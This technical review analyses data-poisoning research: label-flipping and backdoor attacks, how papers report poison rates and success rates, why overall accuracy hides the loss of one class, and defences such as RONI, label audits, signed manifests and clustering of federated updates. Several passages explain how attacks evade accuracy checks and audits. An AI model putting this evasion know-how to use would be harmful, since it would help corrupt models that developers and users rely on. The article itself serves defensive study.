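$$\text{poisoning rate}=\text{flipped share}\times\pi_v$$

The poisoning rate indicates how much of the dataset an attacker must control, and the flipped share indicates how strongly the false labels counteract the true ones. A paper should give both, because a reader can't convert one into the other without $\pi_v$.

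*Poisoned Acoustics* reports a poisoning rate of 0.5% of all training samples, which corresponds to flipping about one truck label in six. Ajmal and colleagues call their 15% a poison rate, but it is a flipped share. They flipped 170 of the 1,134 attack labels, which is 10.6% of the 1,600 training samples. The reported percentages differ by a factor of 30, but the flipped shares are nearly equal.

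Perifanis and Pavlidis use both denominators in one column of results. With 30% of clients malicious, the attackers altered almost the same number of sketches for label flipping (888) as for the backdoor (843). The column lists the first as 64.3% of the circles and the second as 6.8% of all training data, which makes label flipping look as if it required altering far more data.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* doesn't make clear which rows its maximum relabelling rate of "20%" is based on. Each model reads 2,000 labelled rows, half of them malicious. The paper describes the rate as a fraction of the malicious rows, which would mean 200 flipped labels. But its backdoor experiment, which uses the same series of doses, calculates percentages from all 2,000 rows. That would mean 400 flipped labels, or 40% of the malicious rows.

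For attacks that add examples, Jagielski and colleagues state the dose, $\alpha$, as the ratio of added examples to the group's clean examples. False examples then make up $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ of the group's examples, which is half at $\alpha=1$ and two-thirds at $\alpha=2$.

### Small test classes and few training runs

A rate measured on $n$ test images has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

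where $p$ is the true rate. For 600 of 1,000 images, a 95% confidence interval runs from 57% to 63%. For 12 of 20 images, which is also 60%, it runs from 39% to 78%. (These intervals and those below use Wilson's method, which remains reliable for small samples.)

In the power-line test against a defence, PoiCGAN had a success rate of 56.5%, and two rival attacks had 8.7% each. If the victim class had 23 images, 8.7% is two images, and the confidence intervals are 37% to 74% for PoiCGAN and 2% to 27% for each rival. The clean model for this task was only 88.4% accurate, so it might have misclassified the two images counted as successes for each rival even without an attack.

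The rates for the other two tasks in that comparison are all multiples of 5%. For steel defects, Liu and colleagues describe a test set with 90 images per class, but no whole number of images out of 90 gives the reported 25.0%. The rate must come from a different number of images, perhaps 20, or from averaging or rounding. Reporting the image counts behind each percentage would have made clear which.

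A rate of zero also needs a confidence interval. Ajmal and colleagues' classifier missed none of 284 attacks at the lower doses, but its true miss rate could still be about 1%.

These intervals reflect only the choice of test images. Retraining the model with a different random seed can change the result far more. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* repeats each experiment ten times because the outcome depends on which clients are malicious. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each setting once. Their 12.6% is 63 of 500 circles, so the test images alone give an interval of 10% to 16%. If three different clients had been malicious, the result could easily have fallen outside that interval, since those clients might have held far fewer circles. The test images may also have favoured the defender, because 403 of the 500 had been in the model's original training data.

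For repeated runs, an interval for the average is

$$\bar{a}\pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average over $m$ runs, $s$ is the standard deviation between runs, and $t$ is a factor that grows when there are few of them. With three runs, the 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way. With five it extends 1.2, and with ten only 0.7.

Readers also need to know what a "±" stands for before they compare results across papers. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, it is the standard deviation over five trials. TabICL, one of the models tested, has an accuracy of 88.2 ± 7.3% at the largest dose, or a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 97%. *Poisoned Acoustics* reports a 95% interval directly, 88% to 100% from three seeds. Comparing that interval with the unconverted ± 7.3% would make the TabICL result look more precise than it is.

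An attack that works repeatedly in one laboratory may not work in another. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* came close to FLIP's published figures for the wave trigger. For another attack, it reported nearly the same clean accuracy as the original paper (89.94% against 89.91%) but a success rate of 32.4%, against the original 99.9%.

### Five recent papers side by side

The table shows what five papers from 2026 report for attacks with false labels on one class.

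| Paper | What it measures | Result | Amount of poison | Clean model | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Poisoned Acoustics* | Trucks predicted as cars | 95.7% | 0.5% of all labels | Not subtracted | 3 seeds, 95% interval |
| Liu and colleagues | Victim images predicted as destination | 83.97%, average of three tasks | 40% of clients, all their data | Not subtracted | No interval for the average |
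| Ajmal and colleagues | Network attacks predicted as benign | 38.7% | 15% of attack labels | Not subtracted, but no misses at lower doses | 5 starting points |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis | Circles predicted as donuts | 12.6% | 64.3% of circles | 0.6%, reported separately | 1 run |
| *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* | Overall accuracy | 88.2% for TabICL | "20%", base unclear | Accuracy without poison | 5 trials, standard deviation |

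The TabICL result is an overall accuracy, so it can't be compared with the others. The other four papers use the same formula, so their percentages at least count the same kind of event. Subtracting the clean rate would lower the circle result to 12.0 points. Making the same correction for trucks and for PoiCGAN's three tasks requires the clean model's destination rate for the same classes.

Even after that correction, we couldn't use the numbers to rank the attacks. Perifanis and Pavlidis relabelled nearly four times as large a share of their victim class as *Poisoned Acoustics* did, with much less effect. But they started from a model that already recognised circles and retrained only its last layer. Comparisons within one paper are safer. PoiCGAN and its rivals were tested on the same models and images, so any clean error rate cancels out of the differences between their success rates.

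None of these rates should be ranked with a backdoor's attack success rate (ASR), which is measured on triggered inputs. They also can't be compared with the thresholds of Rose and colleagues, which are amounts of poison.

### The numbers a paper should give

Six counts are enough to calculate every untriggered rate above for the victim class, apart from those that require matching the two models image by image. They are the numbers of victim examples that the clean and the poisoned model each classify correctly, assign to the destination class, or assign to some other class. A paper that prints them lets readers choose their own definition of success. At a minimum, it should give:

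- the six counts, from a clean and a poisoned model trained in the same way
- the change in recall for the destination class, and the largest loss in any other class
- the number of corrupted examples, the flipped share and the poisoning rate
- the number of training runs, what changed between them (random seed, choice of malicious clients, choice of flipped examples), and a 95% interval for the corrected rate
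- for a backdoor, the same counts with and without the trigger, for each class that the attacker wants to redirect

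## Why overall accuracy can miss the loss of a class

A developer who checks only overall accuracy before releasing a model may not notice that it has stopped recognising one class. Overall accuracy weights each class's recall by the class's share $w_c$ of the test set. If the clean and the poisoned model face the same test examples, the weights stay fixed, and subtracting one accuracy from the other gives

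$$\Delta A=\sum_c w_c\,\Delta R_c$$

where $\Delta R_c$ is the change in recall for class $c$. A 70-point loss of recall therefore costs 7 points of overall accuracy if the class makes up 10% of the test set, and 0.7 points if it makes up 1%.

In a test set with $K$ equally common classes, losing one class completely lowers overall accuracy by at most $100/K$ percentage points. That is one point for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and a tenth of a point for ImageNet, which has 1,000. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes malicious code that relabels a chosen cluster of images in memory during the last two passes of training. Overall performance stayed at 80–81% on ImageNet and 76–77% on CIFAR-100. The one-point range on ImageNet is ten times the largest drop that losing one class could cause.

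### Gains elsewhere

Overall accuracy often drops by less than the victim class's share of the test set suggests, because accuracy on other classes rises. Each class is a tenth of the test set in the experiments in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*. When recall on the dog class fell to zero, that loss alone should have lowered overall accuracy by 6.9 points, but the actual drop was 3.9. The same effect occurred, but was smaller, when 10% of clients were malicious.

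| Victim and destination | Victim recall lost (points) | Destination recall gained (points) | Share of the accuracy loss hidden by the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → cat | 6.12 | 3.00 | 49% |
| Car → truck | 6.22 | 2.28 | 37% |
| Airplane → bird | 6.28 | 1.58 | 25% |
| Shirt → T-shirt | 8.87 | 2.59 | 29% |
| Coat → shirt | 9.96 | 2.40 | 24% |
| Trousers → dress | 2.23 | 0.25 | 11% |

Within each dataset, the destination class's gain in accuracy offset more of the victim class's loss when the clean model more often mistook the victim for the destination. This makes sense because the destination class can only gain examples that the clean model got wrong, and a model that mistakes dogs for cats usually also mistakes cats for dogs. An attack on two similar classes is therefore harder to detect from overall accuracy than an equally damaging attack on two dissimilar ones.

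A common destination class hides even more. If the victim class loses $L_v$ points of recall, the destination class can cancel the whole effect on accuracy by gaining

$$G_d=\frac{w_v}{w_d}\,L_v$$

Overall accuracy can stay the same even when accuracy on the victim class falls by ninety points. If the destination class has thirty times as many test examples, a three-point gain in its accuracy is enough to offset that loss.

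### How small a drop an evaluator can see

Accuracy also varies between training runs without any poisoning. If $s$ is the standard deviation between runs, the accuracies of two clean models will differ by up to about $2.8s$ in 95% of cases. If $s$ is half a percentage point, a drop of less than 1.4 points between one clean and one poisoned run could be chance. The poisoned model could then misclassify every example of a class that makes up 1% of the test set, and the drop in overall accuracy would be too small to distinguish from chance.

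The quantum classifier that Ajmal and colleagues tested had an $s$ of 8 points, so two clean runs could differ by more than 22. The poisoning should still have been visible in overall accuracy, because network attacks made up 71% of the training pool. If the test set had the same mix, missing 38.7% of them lowered accuracy by about 27 points, and the fall in false alarms raised it by only two or three. The same loss of recall in a class that made up 10% of the test set would have lowered accuracy by less than four points.

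### *Poisoned Acoustics*: 48 relabelled trucks

*Poisoned Acoustics* gives a striking example of a hidden loss. Its dataset has about 9,600 clips of single vehicles in six classes, recorded at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars make up 84.4% of the clips and trucks 2.7%, or about 260 clips. A small network learned to classify the vehicles from spectrograms, which are images of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. The attack relabelled randomly chosen truck clips in the training data as cars, and the network was trained three times at each dose.

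| Trucks relabelled | Share of the 182 or so training trucks | Test trucks classified as cars | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | "≈0%" | 87.6% |
| 48 | 26% | 95.7% | 87.6% |
| 96 | 53% | 94.9% | 87.4% |
| 192 | over 100% | 95.7% | 86.4% |

The smallest dose is 0.5% of the whole dataset, but only part of the dataset was used for training. The dose covered about one in four of the training trucks, or about one in five of all 260 or so trucks. If the other classes were split in the same proportions, the dose was about 0.7% of the training labels.

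The percentages fit a test set with 39 trucks. Three runs that misclassified 36, 38 and 38 of them as cars would give the reported average of 95.7% and the lower end of its interval, 88.4%. The largest dose is harder to reconcile, because 192 trucks is more than the 182 counted in the training set. Presumably the attacker relabelled all of them, or the count is slightly too low.

#### The missing 2.6 points

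If the clean model recognised nearly every truck, failing to recognise 95.7% of them should have lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, but accuracy didn't change. *Poisoned Acoustics* explains that the expected loss, which it puts at 2.9 points, is smaller than the variation between training runs. But it doesn't report that variation, and at the smallest dose, random variation would have had to cancel the loss almost exactly.

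Car recall may have risen instead. By the formula above, a gain of about three points, or about 37 of the roughly 1,200 test cars, would have been enough. This would be possible only if the clean model had misclassified at least that many cars.

It is also possible that the clean model already missed most trucks. Its accuracy was 87.6%, and a program that always answers "car" would score about 84% on this dataset. If the clean model recognised every car, it recognised only about a fifth to a quarter of the other vehicles. Its recall for trucks would show how many it missed, but *Poisoned Acoustics* doesn't report it.

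The result also looks suspicious under the threshold formula. Cars are about 31 times as common as trucks, so an ideal clean model classifies a clip as a truck only when it is at least 31 times as typical of trucks as of cars. Relabelling 26% of the trucks raises that threshold to about 65. For the attack to turn near-perfect recall into almost none, nearly all the truck clips would have to have ratios between 31 and 65. Real networks often do worse than the formula predicts, but such a coincidence would be very unlikely. It is also suspicious that relabelling a quarter of the trucks did as much damage as relabelling all of them.

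Other models have trouble recognising trucks even when their training data isn't poisoned. Ashhad, Goenka and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Vehicle Sub-type Classification for Acoustic Traffic Monitoring*, trained a network on a German dataset of traffic sounds. The network was 94.24% accurate overall but recognised only 22% of trucks. Twenty people who each listened to five truck clips also had difficulty, classifying 61% of the clips as cars.

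The same pattern can occur in image classification. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trains a small network on 90 images of trucks and 400 each of cats, dogs and cars. The network recognises 13 of 150 test trucks and classifies 103 as cars, although all the labels are correct.

The most likely explanation for the missing points therefore seems to be that the clean model was already weak. The "≈0%" in the first row of the table complicates this explanation. If that figure is right, the clean model almost never mistook trucks for cars, so it must have either recognised them or mistaken them for something else, such as buses. But the figure may be an assumption rather than a measurement, since it is the only success rate in the table without a decimal place or an interval. The 95.7% measures how badly the poisoned model performed, but readers can't tell how much of that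 the 48 labels caused until someone publishes the clean model's predictions for trucks.

#### A backdoor whose trigger did nothing

In a second experiment, the attacker also stamped a 12-by-12-pixel white square in the corner of each relabelled truck's spectrogram. The resulting model classified 94.87% of test trucks as cars, whether or not their spectrograms had the square. Its overall accuracy was 87.44%.

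*Poisoned Acoustics* calls this "trigger-dominance collapse" and attributes it to the rarity of trucks, arguing that poisoning a quarter of them left too few clean examples for the model to learn what a truck sounds like. But about 134 correctly labelled trucks remained, none of them with the square. A network that can detect the square should be able to use it to separate the two groups, as backdoored image classifiers do. The two rates would also be equal if the clean model already classified nearly all trucks as cars, because the square would have almost no predictions left to change. Testing a clean model with and without the square would distinguish the two explanations.

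#### The bound on lost accuracy

*Poisoned Acoustics* also gives a general limit. If $\beta$ is the victim class's share of the training data, it states that a complete attack on that class can lower overall accuracy by at most $\beta$, whatever the model or the attack. The decomposition shows that this needs two corrections. The share that matters is the one in the test set, and the limit holds only if the other classes don't lose accuracy on balance. With $R_v$ for the clean model's recall on the victim class, the corrected limit is

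$$\text{accuracy lost}\le w_v R_v$$

In the textbook example, trucks are 7% of the training images but 25% of the test images, so a model with perfect recall for trucks could lose up to 25 points of overall accuracy on the test set, rather than 7. Using the test share instead of the training share makes little difference in *Poisoned Acoustics*, where trucks seem to be about equally rare in both sets. Changes in other classes matter more there. Between the smallest and the largest dose, overall accuracy fell by 1.2 points while the error on trucks stayed the same, so nearly all of that drop came from other classes, whether through the attack or by chance.

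*Poisoned Acoustics* then calls attacks on rare classes "provably invisible" to accuracy monitoring. The bound doesn't prove this, because a developer who trains several models and tests them on enough data can detect even a 2.6-point loss. The paper also extends its conclusions to thermal cameras, radio receivers, radar and lidar without testing any of them, although the arithmetic applies wherever a class is rare in the test set.

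It proposes protecting the data rather than watching accuracy. Each stage of the pipeline signs its output, and a Merkle tree condenses the whole dataset into one short code that changes if anyone alters a single label. The trainer checks the code before loading the data. This would stop an insider who edits labels after the signing, but not a dishonest annotator who supplies false labels beforehand, because the developer would sign those too.

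### Macro averages

A macro average gives every class the same weight, however rare it is. Macro recall is the plain average of the recalls:

$$\text{macro recall}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}R_c$$

With six classes, trucks count for a sixth of macro recall but only 2.7% of accuracy. A fall in truck recall from 100% to about 4% would lower macro recall by 16 points, which is hard to overlook. But if truck recall started at only 22%, even a fall to zero would lower macro recall by less than four points.

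Macro recall is also limited because it gives each class a weight of only $1/K$. With 1,000 classes, the complete loss of one lowers macro recall by at most 0.1 percentage points. When all classes are equally common in the test set, macro recall equals overall accuracy, so it adds no information. Gains in the destination class's recall also offset the targeted class's losses in macro recall, as they do in accuracy.

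Macro-F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, $F_1=2PR/(P+R)$, where $R$ is recall and $P$ is precision, the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. The two averages can rank models differently. Ashhad and colleagues retrained their network on a balanced selection of clips, with extra copies of truck and motorcycle clips at altered speeds, and tested it on the same recordings as before. The averages in the table and the second accuracy are calculated from the scores they report for each class.

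| Training data | Car recall | Truck recall | Overall accuracy | Macro recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 98% | 22% | 94% | 77% | 0.81 |
| Balanced | 64% | 84% | about 83% | 83% | 0.76 |

A developer who chose between these models by overall accuracy or macro-F1 would pick the one that misses nearly four trucks in five. That model has the higher macro-F1 because the balanced model labels so many cars as trucks that only 27% of its "truck" predictions are correct. An attack that turned the balanced model into the one that misses most trucks would raise overall accuracy by about ten points.

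### When accuracy and macro-F1 fall together

Random label flipping is much easier to see in overall accuracy. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, the attacker picked training examples from all classes and gave each a random wrong label. Accuracy and macro-F1 fell almost equally, and the two drops differed by at most 0.2 points across all 18 combinations of dataset, model and dose. The paper concludes that the damage was not confined to a few classes.

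The conclusion is surely right, given how the attack works, but the comparison is weaker evidence for it than it appears. The test sets had equal numbers of examples from each class, so accuracy and macro recall would have fallen by the same amount even if the attack had harmed only one class.

Macro-F1 changes a little differently from accuracy. Suppose a model recognises 90% of each of ten equally common classes, with its errors spread evenly, and an attack cuts one class's recall to 20% by making the model assign the lost examples to a second class. Accuracy falls by 7 points and macro-F1 by 8.3, because the second class loses precision. On balanced data, a gap of more than a point between the two drops would therefore be a weak hint of a class-targeted attack, but a confusion matrix would show the damage directly.

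Overall accuracy can also make an attack on one class look like damage to every class. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* relabels only malicious rows as benign and describes the result as broad degradation. TabICL's accuracy fell from about 99% at the lower doses to 88.2% at the largest. If half of the test rows were malicious and the benign ones were unaffected, the model had started to miss more than one in five malicious rows. Under the same assumption, recall fell by only one or two points for TabPFN-2.5, the other model given the false labels.

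### Defences that check overall validation accuracy

Some defences use overall accuracy to decide which training data to accept. The oldest is *reject on negative impact* (RONI). The developer trains one model on trusted data and a second on the same data plus a suspicious batch, then tests both on a *validation set*, a separate set of examples with trustworthy labels. If the second model is less accurate by more than a chosen margin, the developer rejects the batch.

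*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) adapts this to client updates. For each client, the server

1. combines all the updates into a model,
2. combines all except that client's into a second model,
3. measures the error of both on the validation set, and
4. takes the difference as the client's impact.

The server then discards the updates with the worst impact and combines the rest. The number it discards equals the largest number of malicious clients it expects. A second version uses the loss instead of the error. Researchers still compare new defences with the error version, as in *FedGraM* (2025), where it is called RONI.

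The 2019 experiments had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and a validation set of 100 handwritten digits. The attackers manipulated their updates directly to ruin the whole model, which should be the easiest kind of attack for an overall check to catch. The server combined updates by one of three rules designed to withstand malicious clients. Trimmed mean drops extreme values before averaging, the median takes the middle value, and Krum keeps the update that is closest to the others.

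| Server's rule | Rule the attack was designed for | Error without attack | Error under attack | With error check | With loss check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Krum | Krum | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% |

The loss check undid the attack completely in two of these cases, but the error check did little and once made things worse by removing honest clients. This is probably because the error on 100 examples can change only in steps of one percentage point, and leaving out one client in 100 often changes no prediction. The loss changes whenever the model's confidence in the right class changes. If the probability the model gives to that class falls from 90% to 60%, the loss for that example rises by 0.41, although the prediction is still correct.

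#### What a Flip attack has to get past

None of these experiments used an attack on a single class. The decomposition shows what to expect from one. If the server rejects anything that lowers validation accuracy by more than a margin $\tau$, a harmful batch or update still passes when

$$w_v L_v-\sum_{c\neq v}w_c G_c\le\tau$$

where $L_v$ is the recall that the victim class loses and $G_c$ is the recall that each other class gains. A malicious client that relabels one class and trains honestly on the rest improves the model on the other classes, which helps its update to pass. In a validation set of 100 examples, a class with trucks' share of 2.7% would have two or three examples, so the server could hardly measure its recall in the first place.

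Checking the loss also helps, but only to a degree. Suppose an attack lowers the probability that a model gives to "truck" for actual trucks from 90% to 1%. The loss on each truck rises by 4.5, but if trucks make up 2.7% of the examples, the average loss rises by only 0.12.

An attacker can also spread the damage over many small batches. If the developer compares each new model only with the previous one, each drop in accuracy may stay within the margin while accuracy on the class gradually collapses. The developer can avoid this by comparing every new model with the same clean model.

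The validation labels have to be clean as well. If the developer sets aside part of the poisoned data for validation, a share $q$ of the victim class's labels will be false, and a model that makes the attacker's mistake will be marked correct on those examples. If the clean model classifies every victim-class example correctly and the poisoned model assigns every one to the destination class, the measured loss of accuracy shrinks from $w_v$ to $w_v(1-2q)$. The measured loss is zero when $q = 1/2$, and for larger $q$ the poisoned model scores higher than the clean one.

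#### When the check works

Overall accuracy does reveal the loss of a class if the class is common in the validation set, the clean model recognised it well, and accuracy on the other classes gains little from its loss. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) gives an example with handwritten digits. Ten honest clients held one digit each, and an attacker added two fake clients, or *sybils*, whose 1s were labelled 7. Recall for 1s fell from 96.5% to zero, and accuracy on the other digits fell from 90.2% to 88.8%. Since 1s are about 11% of the test digits, overall accuracy fell by about 12 points, which anyone comparing the finished model with a clean one would notice.

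Finding the clients responsible is harder. Fung and colleagues applied RONI to each client's updates in a similar attack with five sybils, using 10,000 validation digits spread evenly over the classes. Over 3,000 rounds, all five sybils received negative scores, but so did nine of the ten honest clients. Each honest client held only one digit, and a client that holds only 3s pushes the model towards predicting 3, which lowers the model's accuracy on the other digits. The one honest client with a positive score held the 1s, probably because its updates repaired the sybils' damage. A server that rejected every client with a negative score would have stopped the attack, but it would also have lost the honest clients' training data for nine of the ten digits.

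Asking clients to check the model creates a similar problem. In one scheme, each client reports how accurately the shared model predicts its own labels, and the server gradually excludes clients with low scores. But an honest client's score depends on which classes it holds. If a model recognises 90% of cars and 40% of cats, a client with 80% cats and 20% cars will report about 50%, while a client with the reverse mix will report about 80%. If the second client mislabelled cars making up a quarter of its data, it could still report about 58%, which is higher than the honest first client's score.

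*AntiFLipper* tested this kind of feedback on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, all honest. When the clients held very different mixes of classes, the server wrongly excluded 18.3 of them on average, and accuracy was 16.3%, compared with 57.6% for plain averaging with no defence. The server excluded no clients after it adjusted each client's expected score for that client's mix of classes.

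## Defences that look at single classes

To detect an attack on one class, a defender can check the labels before training, the clients' updates during federated training, or the finished model's recall on each class.

### Signing and counting labels

The simplest safeguard, described in *Poisoned Acoustics*, is a signed code for the whole dataset that reveals any later change to a label. Each training example gets a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from its identifier, label, recording and spectrogram, and the dataset's code combines these hashes. The developer can publish the dataset's code in a log that allows additions but no edits, so that nobody can replace it later.

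A hash can detect a label flip only if it covers the label. The paper's table of controls lists hashes of the spectrogram files as enough to detect a flip, but the paper's attack leaves the spectrograms unchanged, so those hashes would still match.

Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, adapt a system for authenticating images, video and audio. The dataset's creator hashes the data and labels, records the hashes in a *manifest*, and signs it. Before training, the developer checks the signature and recomputes the hashes. The training software, finished model and test set can also have manifests, which can refer to one another so that a user can trace a model back to its data.

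A valid signature shows who published the labels, but not whether they are correct. If each annotator signs their own labels, a developer who finds a few false ones after an attack can discard or recheck all the labels that person signed.

*Poisoned Acoustics* also recommends an alert when the mix of labels shifts. Its smallest attack would have cut the number of truck labels in the training set from about 182 to 134. A drop of 48 would stand out to a developer who expected 182, because chance would typically move the count by only 13 or 14. The same 48 labels would increase the car count by less than 1%. The check works only if the developer knows how common trucks should be, and an attacker can defeat it by also relabelling 48 cars as trucks.

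### Auditing labels before training

A label audit is a search for labels that don't fit their inputs. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* tests audits against the FLIP attack, which plants a backdoor by changing only labels. The defender has the images and their labels but no trusted examples, and doesn't know which classes the attacker chose.

The researchers first reproduced FLIP on CIFAR-10 with 1,500 changed labels. Their result for the wave trigger closely matched the original. Their result for a patch trigger was much weaker, but it is weak evidence about the original because they placed the patch in one corner of the image, while the original experiment used all four corners.

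FLIP picks labels from the whole training set. In practice it concentrated on one pair of classes, although the method does not require this.

| Intended attack | Changed labels on victim images | Changed labels naming the destination | Changes from victim to destination, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck → deer | 1,297 of 1,500 | 1,209 of 1,500 | 1,006 |
| Dog → cat | 1,416 of 1,500 | 1,499 of 1,500 | 1,415 |

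The last column follows from the other two. An audit that finds only some of these labels should still reveal which pair of classes the attacker chose.

#### Which features the audit reads

The paper compares two main kinds of audit. A neighbour audit finds the 20 images most similar to a given one and measures how many have a different label. A prototype audit averages the features of all images that share a label, then checks whether an image fits another class's average better than its own:

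$$\text{suspicion}=\max_k\,\cos(h,m_k)-\cos(h,m_y)$$

Here $h$ is the image's list of features, $m_k$ is the average for label $k$, $y$ is the recorded label, and the cosine measures how closely two lists match. A high score suggests a false label. Because false labels also distort the averages, one version drops the 20% of each class farthest from its average and then recomputes the average.

Both audits work only if the features still reflect what is in the image. A network trained on the poisoned labels learns to fit them, so its features place relabelled dogs close to cats. With those features, the neighbour audit ranked a relabelled image as more suspicious than a clean one only 54.6% of the time (chance is 50%). With features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels, it did so 96.7% of the time.

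#### Judging an audit by the retrained model

The researchers then deleted the suspicious images, retrained the network and measured the backdoor again. They compared the prototype audit with SPECTRE, an earlier defence that searches the poisoned network's own features.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Overall accuracy | Triggered victim images classified as destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
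| Truck → deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck → deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck → deer | Prototype audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog → cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog → cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog → cat | Prototype audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The prototype audit removed the backdoor for trucks and recovered nearly all the accuracy lost relative to a network trained on clean labels, which reached 92.6%. After the audit, the model still classified about a quarter of the triggered dog images as cats, compared with 6.1% for a clean model.

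Retraining also showed that a method with a better ranking score can be less effective against the backdoor. Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, ranked relabelled dogs above clean images slightly more reliably than the prototype audit did (95.9% against 95.1%). But after both methods deleted the same number of images, the backdoor still worked on 67.3% of dogs with Confident Learning and on 25.7% with the prototype audit. The ranking score covers all 50,000 images, while each method deleted only the few thousand it ranked highest, and among those Confident Learning found roughly half as many false labels as the prototype audit.

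The prototype audit was also the easiest to evade. When the attacker knew about it and chose which dogs to relabel to avoid it, it found 1.4% of the false labels, while the neighbour audit found 58.5% of the same ones. However, the choice of audit made little difference to the retrained network. Catching 45% of the false labels instead of 28% lowered the backdoor's success rate by about two percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance over three runs.

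#### What an audit would do to a Flip attack

These experiments don't include a Flip attack on one class, but a simple calculation suggests the likely result. Suppose a truck's nearest neighbours are all trucks, and the attacker has relabelled a random share $q$ of trucks as cars. A relabelled truck's label will differ from those of about $1-q$ of its neighbours, and a correctly labelled truck's label from those of about $q$. If the audit deletes every image whose label differs from those of most of its neighbours, it will remove the false labels when $q$ is below one half and the true ones when $q$ is above it. The audit therefore fails once $q$ passes one half, which is also when an ideal classifier starts to misclassify clear-cut trucks.

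The audit may harm rare classes even without an attack. If the features don't separate trucks from cars well, most of a truck's neighbours will be cars because cars are common. The audit would then delete correctly labelled trucks and lower the model's accuracy on trucks. Developers should check how many examples an audit removes from each class before retraining.

The published tests avoid this problem because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes and DINOv2 separates them well. A nearest-neighbour classifier using only DINOv2's features labels 96.3% of the images correctly. According to the paper, the audit may not work as well on medical scans or satellite images, which look less like the photographs DINOv2 learned from.

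### Comparing clients' updates for one class

In federated learning, the server has no access to the clients' labels, but it receives the model updates trained on them. Each label affects the last layer's weights, so a client that has relabelled its trucks as cars tends to move the "truck" and "car" weights in the opposite direction from honest clients.

Tolpegin and colleagues use this difference in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*. For each client in each round, the server

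1. subtracts the shared model from the client's model,
2. keeps only the weights that feed the suspected victim class's output,
3. collects these changes over many rounds and puts them on a common scale, and
4. uses *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which the changes vary most, to plot each one as a point in two dimensions.

In the plots, malicious and honest clients form visibly separate groups, whether 2% (one client in 50), 4%, 10% or 20% of clients are malicious. This is true for both photographs and images of clothing, even though the points come from 190 rounds in which the model was changing.

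Tolpegin and colleagues offer only these plots as evidence. They give no rule for deciding which group is malicious, and they don't report how many honest clients a server would exclude by mistake. A server that doesn't know the victim class has to repeat the analysis for every class, which would mean examining 1,000 plots on ImageNet. The clients held evenly mixed data, so honest updates resembled each other far more than they would in most real systems.

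#### Finding the two classes automatically

In the defence by Jebreel and colleagues, the server measures in each round how strongly the clients' updates change the weights of each output class. It takes the two classes with the largest total change as the likely victim and destination, then sorts the clients into two groups using only their changes to those two classes' weights. Each group's score is its share of all clients multiplied by a measure of how much its members' updates differ in direction. The server excludes the group with the lower score. Small groups with similar updates score low, and clients running the same attack tend to produce similar updates.

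One experiment shows why it helps to look at only two classes. A client trained a network with 11 million parameters on its own images, first with the correct labels and then with cat images relabelled as dogs.

| Part of the update | Size, honest | Size, malicious | Angle between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.4° |
| Last layer | 72.9 | 100.2 | 69° |
| Weights for cats and dogs | 23.4 | 64.4 | 115° |
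| Weights for the other eight classes | 55.3 | 66.0 | 18° |

A server that compared whole updates would barely detect the attack, but in the weights for the cat and dog classes, the malicious update points away from the honest one and is almost three times as large.

Jebreel and colleagues tested the defence on handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews, with up to half the clients malicious. On evenly mixed photographs, they report that it excluded every attacker even when half the clients were malicious. It also kept recall steady during training. With 40% of clients malicious, the standard deviation of dog recall over the rounds was 26% of average recall without a defence and 14% with the defence, compared with 13% when nobody attacked.

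Choosing dogs and cats may have made the photographs an easy test. A class's weights change most when the model still makes many mistakes on it, and dogs and cats are easy to confuse even with clean labels, so the server might have picked the right pair without any attack. A rarer confusion, such as trousers with dresses, would be a better test of this step.

For evenly or moderately mixed data, the published algorithm also cannot conclude that nobody is attacking, because it always forms two groups and excludes one. This did little harm in the attack-free tests, but if the only clients with truck examples form the smaller group, the server could repeatedly discard them and leave the model unable to recognise trucks. When each client holds only one class, the algorithm uses a different grouping method, which requires fewer attackers than honest clients with the destination class.

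*GShield* learns a baseline for honest updates from the largest group of similar updates in the first rounds, and later excludes updates that fall outside the normal range. It reports that accuracy on the attacked class improved by 43% to 65%. The method assumes that no attackers take part in those first rounds. If one does, its updates could become part of the baseline.

### AntiFLipper: what accuracy should this client report?

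The server can also ask clients how well the shared model predicts their labels, but honest clients with difficult classes then look suspicious. *AntiFLipper* corrects for this. Each client reports how many examples it has with each label and how many of them the model predicts correctly. The server combines these counts to estimate the model's accuracy on each class, $\hat A_k$, and compares each client's overall accuracy $a_j$ with what its mix of labels predicts:

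$$r_j=a_j-\sum_k\pi_{jk}\hat A_k$$

where $\pi_{jk}$ is the share of client $j$'s examples that have label $k$.

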